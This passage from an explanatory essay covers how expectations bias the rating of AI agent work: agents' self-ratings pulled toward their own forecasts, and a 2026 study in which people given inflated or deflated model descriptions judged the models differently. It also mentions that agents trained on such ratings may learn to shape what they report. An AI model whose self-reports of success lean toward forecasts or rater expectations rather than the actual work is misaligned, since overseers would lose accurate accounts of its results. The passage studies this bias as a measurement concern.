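The order of the parts probably matters. An agent that lists its errors just before rating its success might give them too much weight, which the reliability prompt could encourage. An agent that rereads its forecast might keep its rating too close to it. The software could store the forecast where the agent can't see it and ask for the rating before the list of obstacles. Nobody appears to have tested this complete format.

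### Human reviewers have expectations too

Sending work to a person doesn't remove the influence of expectations. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), Morabito, McDonald and colleagues had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models on three tasks (recreating an image, writing an outreach message and inventing humorous acronyms). Before starting, a third of them saw a page that described their model accurately, a third saw one that described a more capable model, and a third saw one that described a less capable model.

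People who read an inflated description of the model began with a higher opinion of its usefulness and intelligence than people who read a deflated one. Using the model narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model's real capability. The remaining gap in opinion resembles a partial pull toward expectation. Unlike the studies of agents, this experiment assigned expectations at random.

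How much people's opinions changed also had little to do with how well they did on the tasks. The standardised coefficients for task performance were −0.01 and 0.11 on the two measures of opinion, and neither was statistically significant. The coefficients for whether the model had met their expectations were 0.47 and 0.50. These may be larger partly because the same people supplied both ratings, and someone who felt disappointed would probably report it on both scales.

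The participants rated a model in general, not whether a particular piece of work was correct, so a developer with a patch and tests may be less easily swayed. But the result is a reason to let reviewers judge the work before they see the agent's forecast or confident summary. If developers train agents on people's ratings of finished work, those people's expectations can also affect what the agents learn to report.
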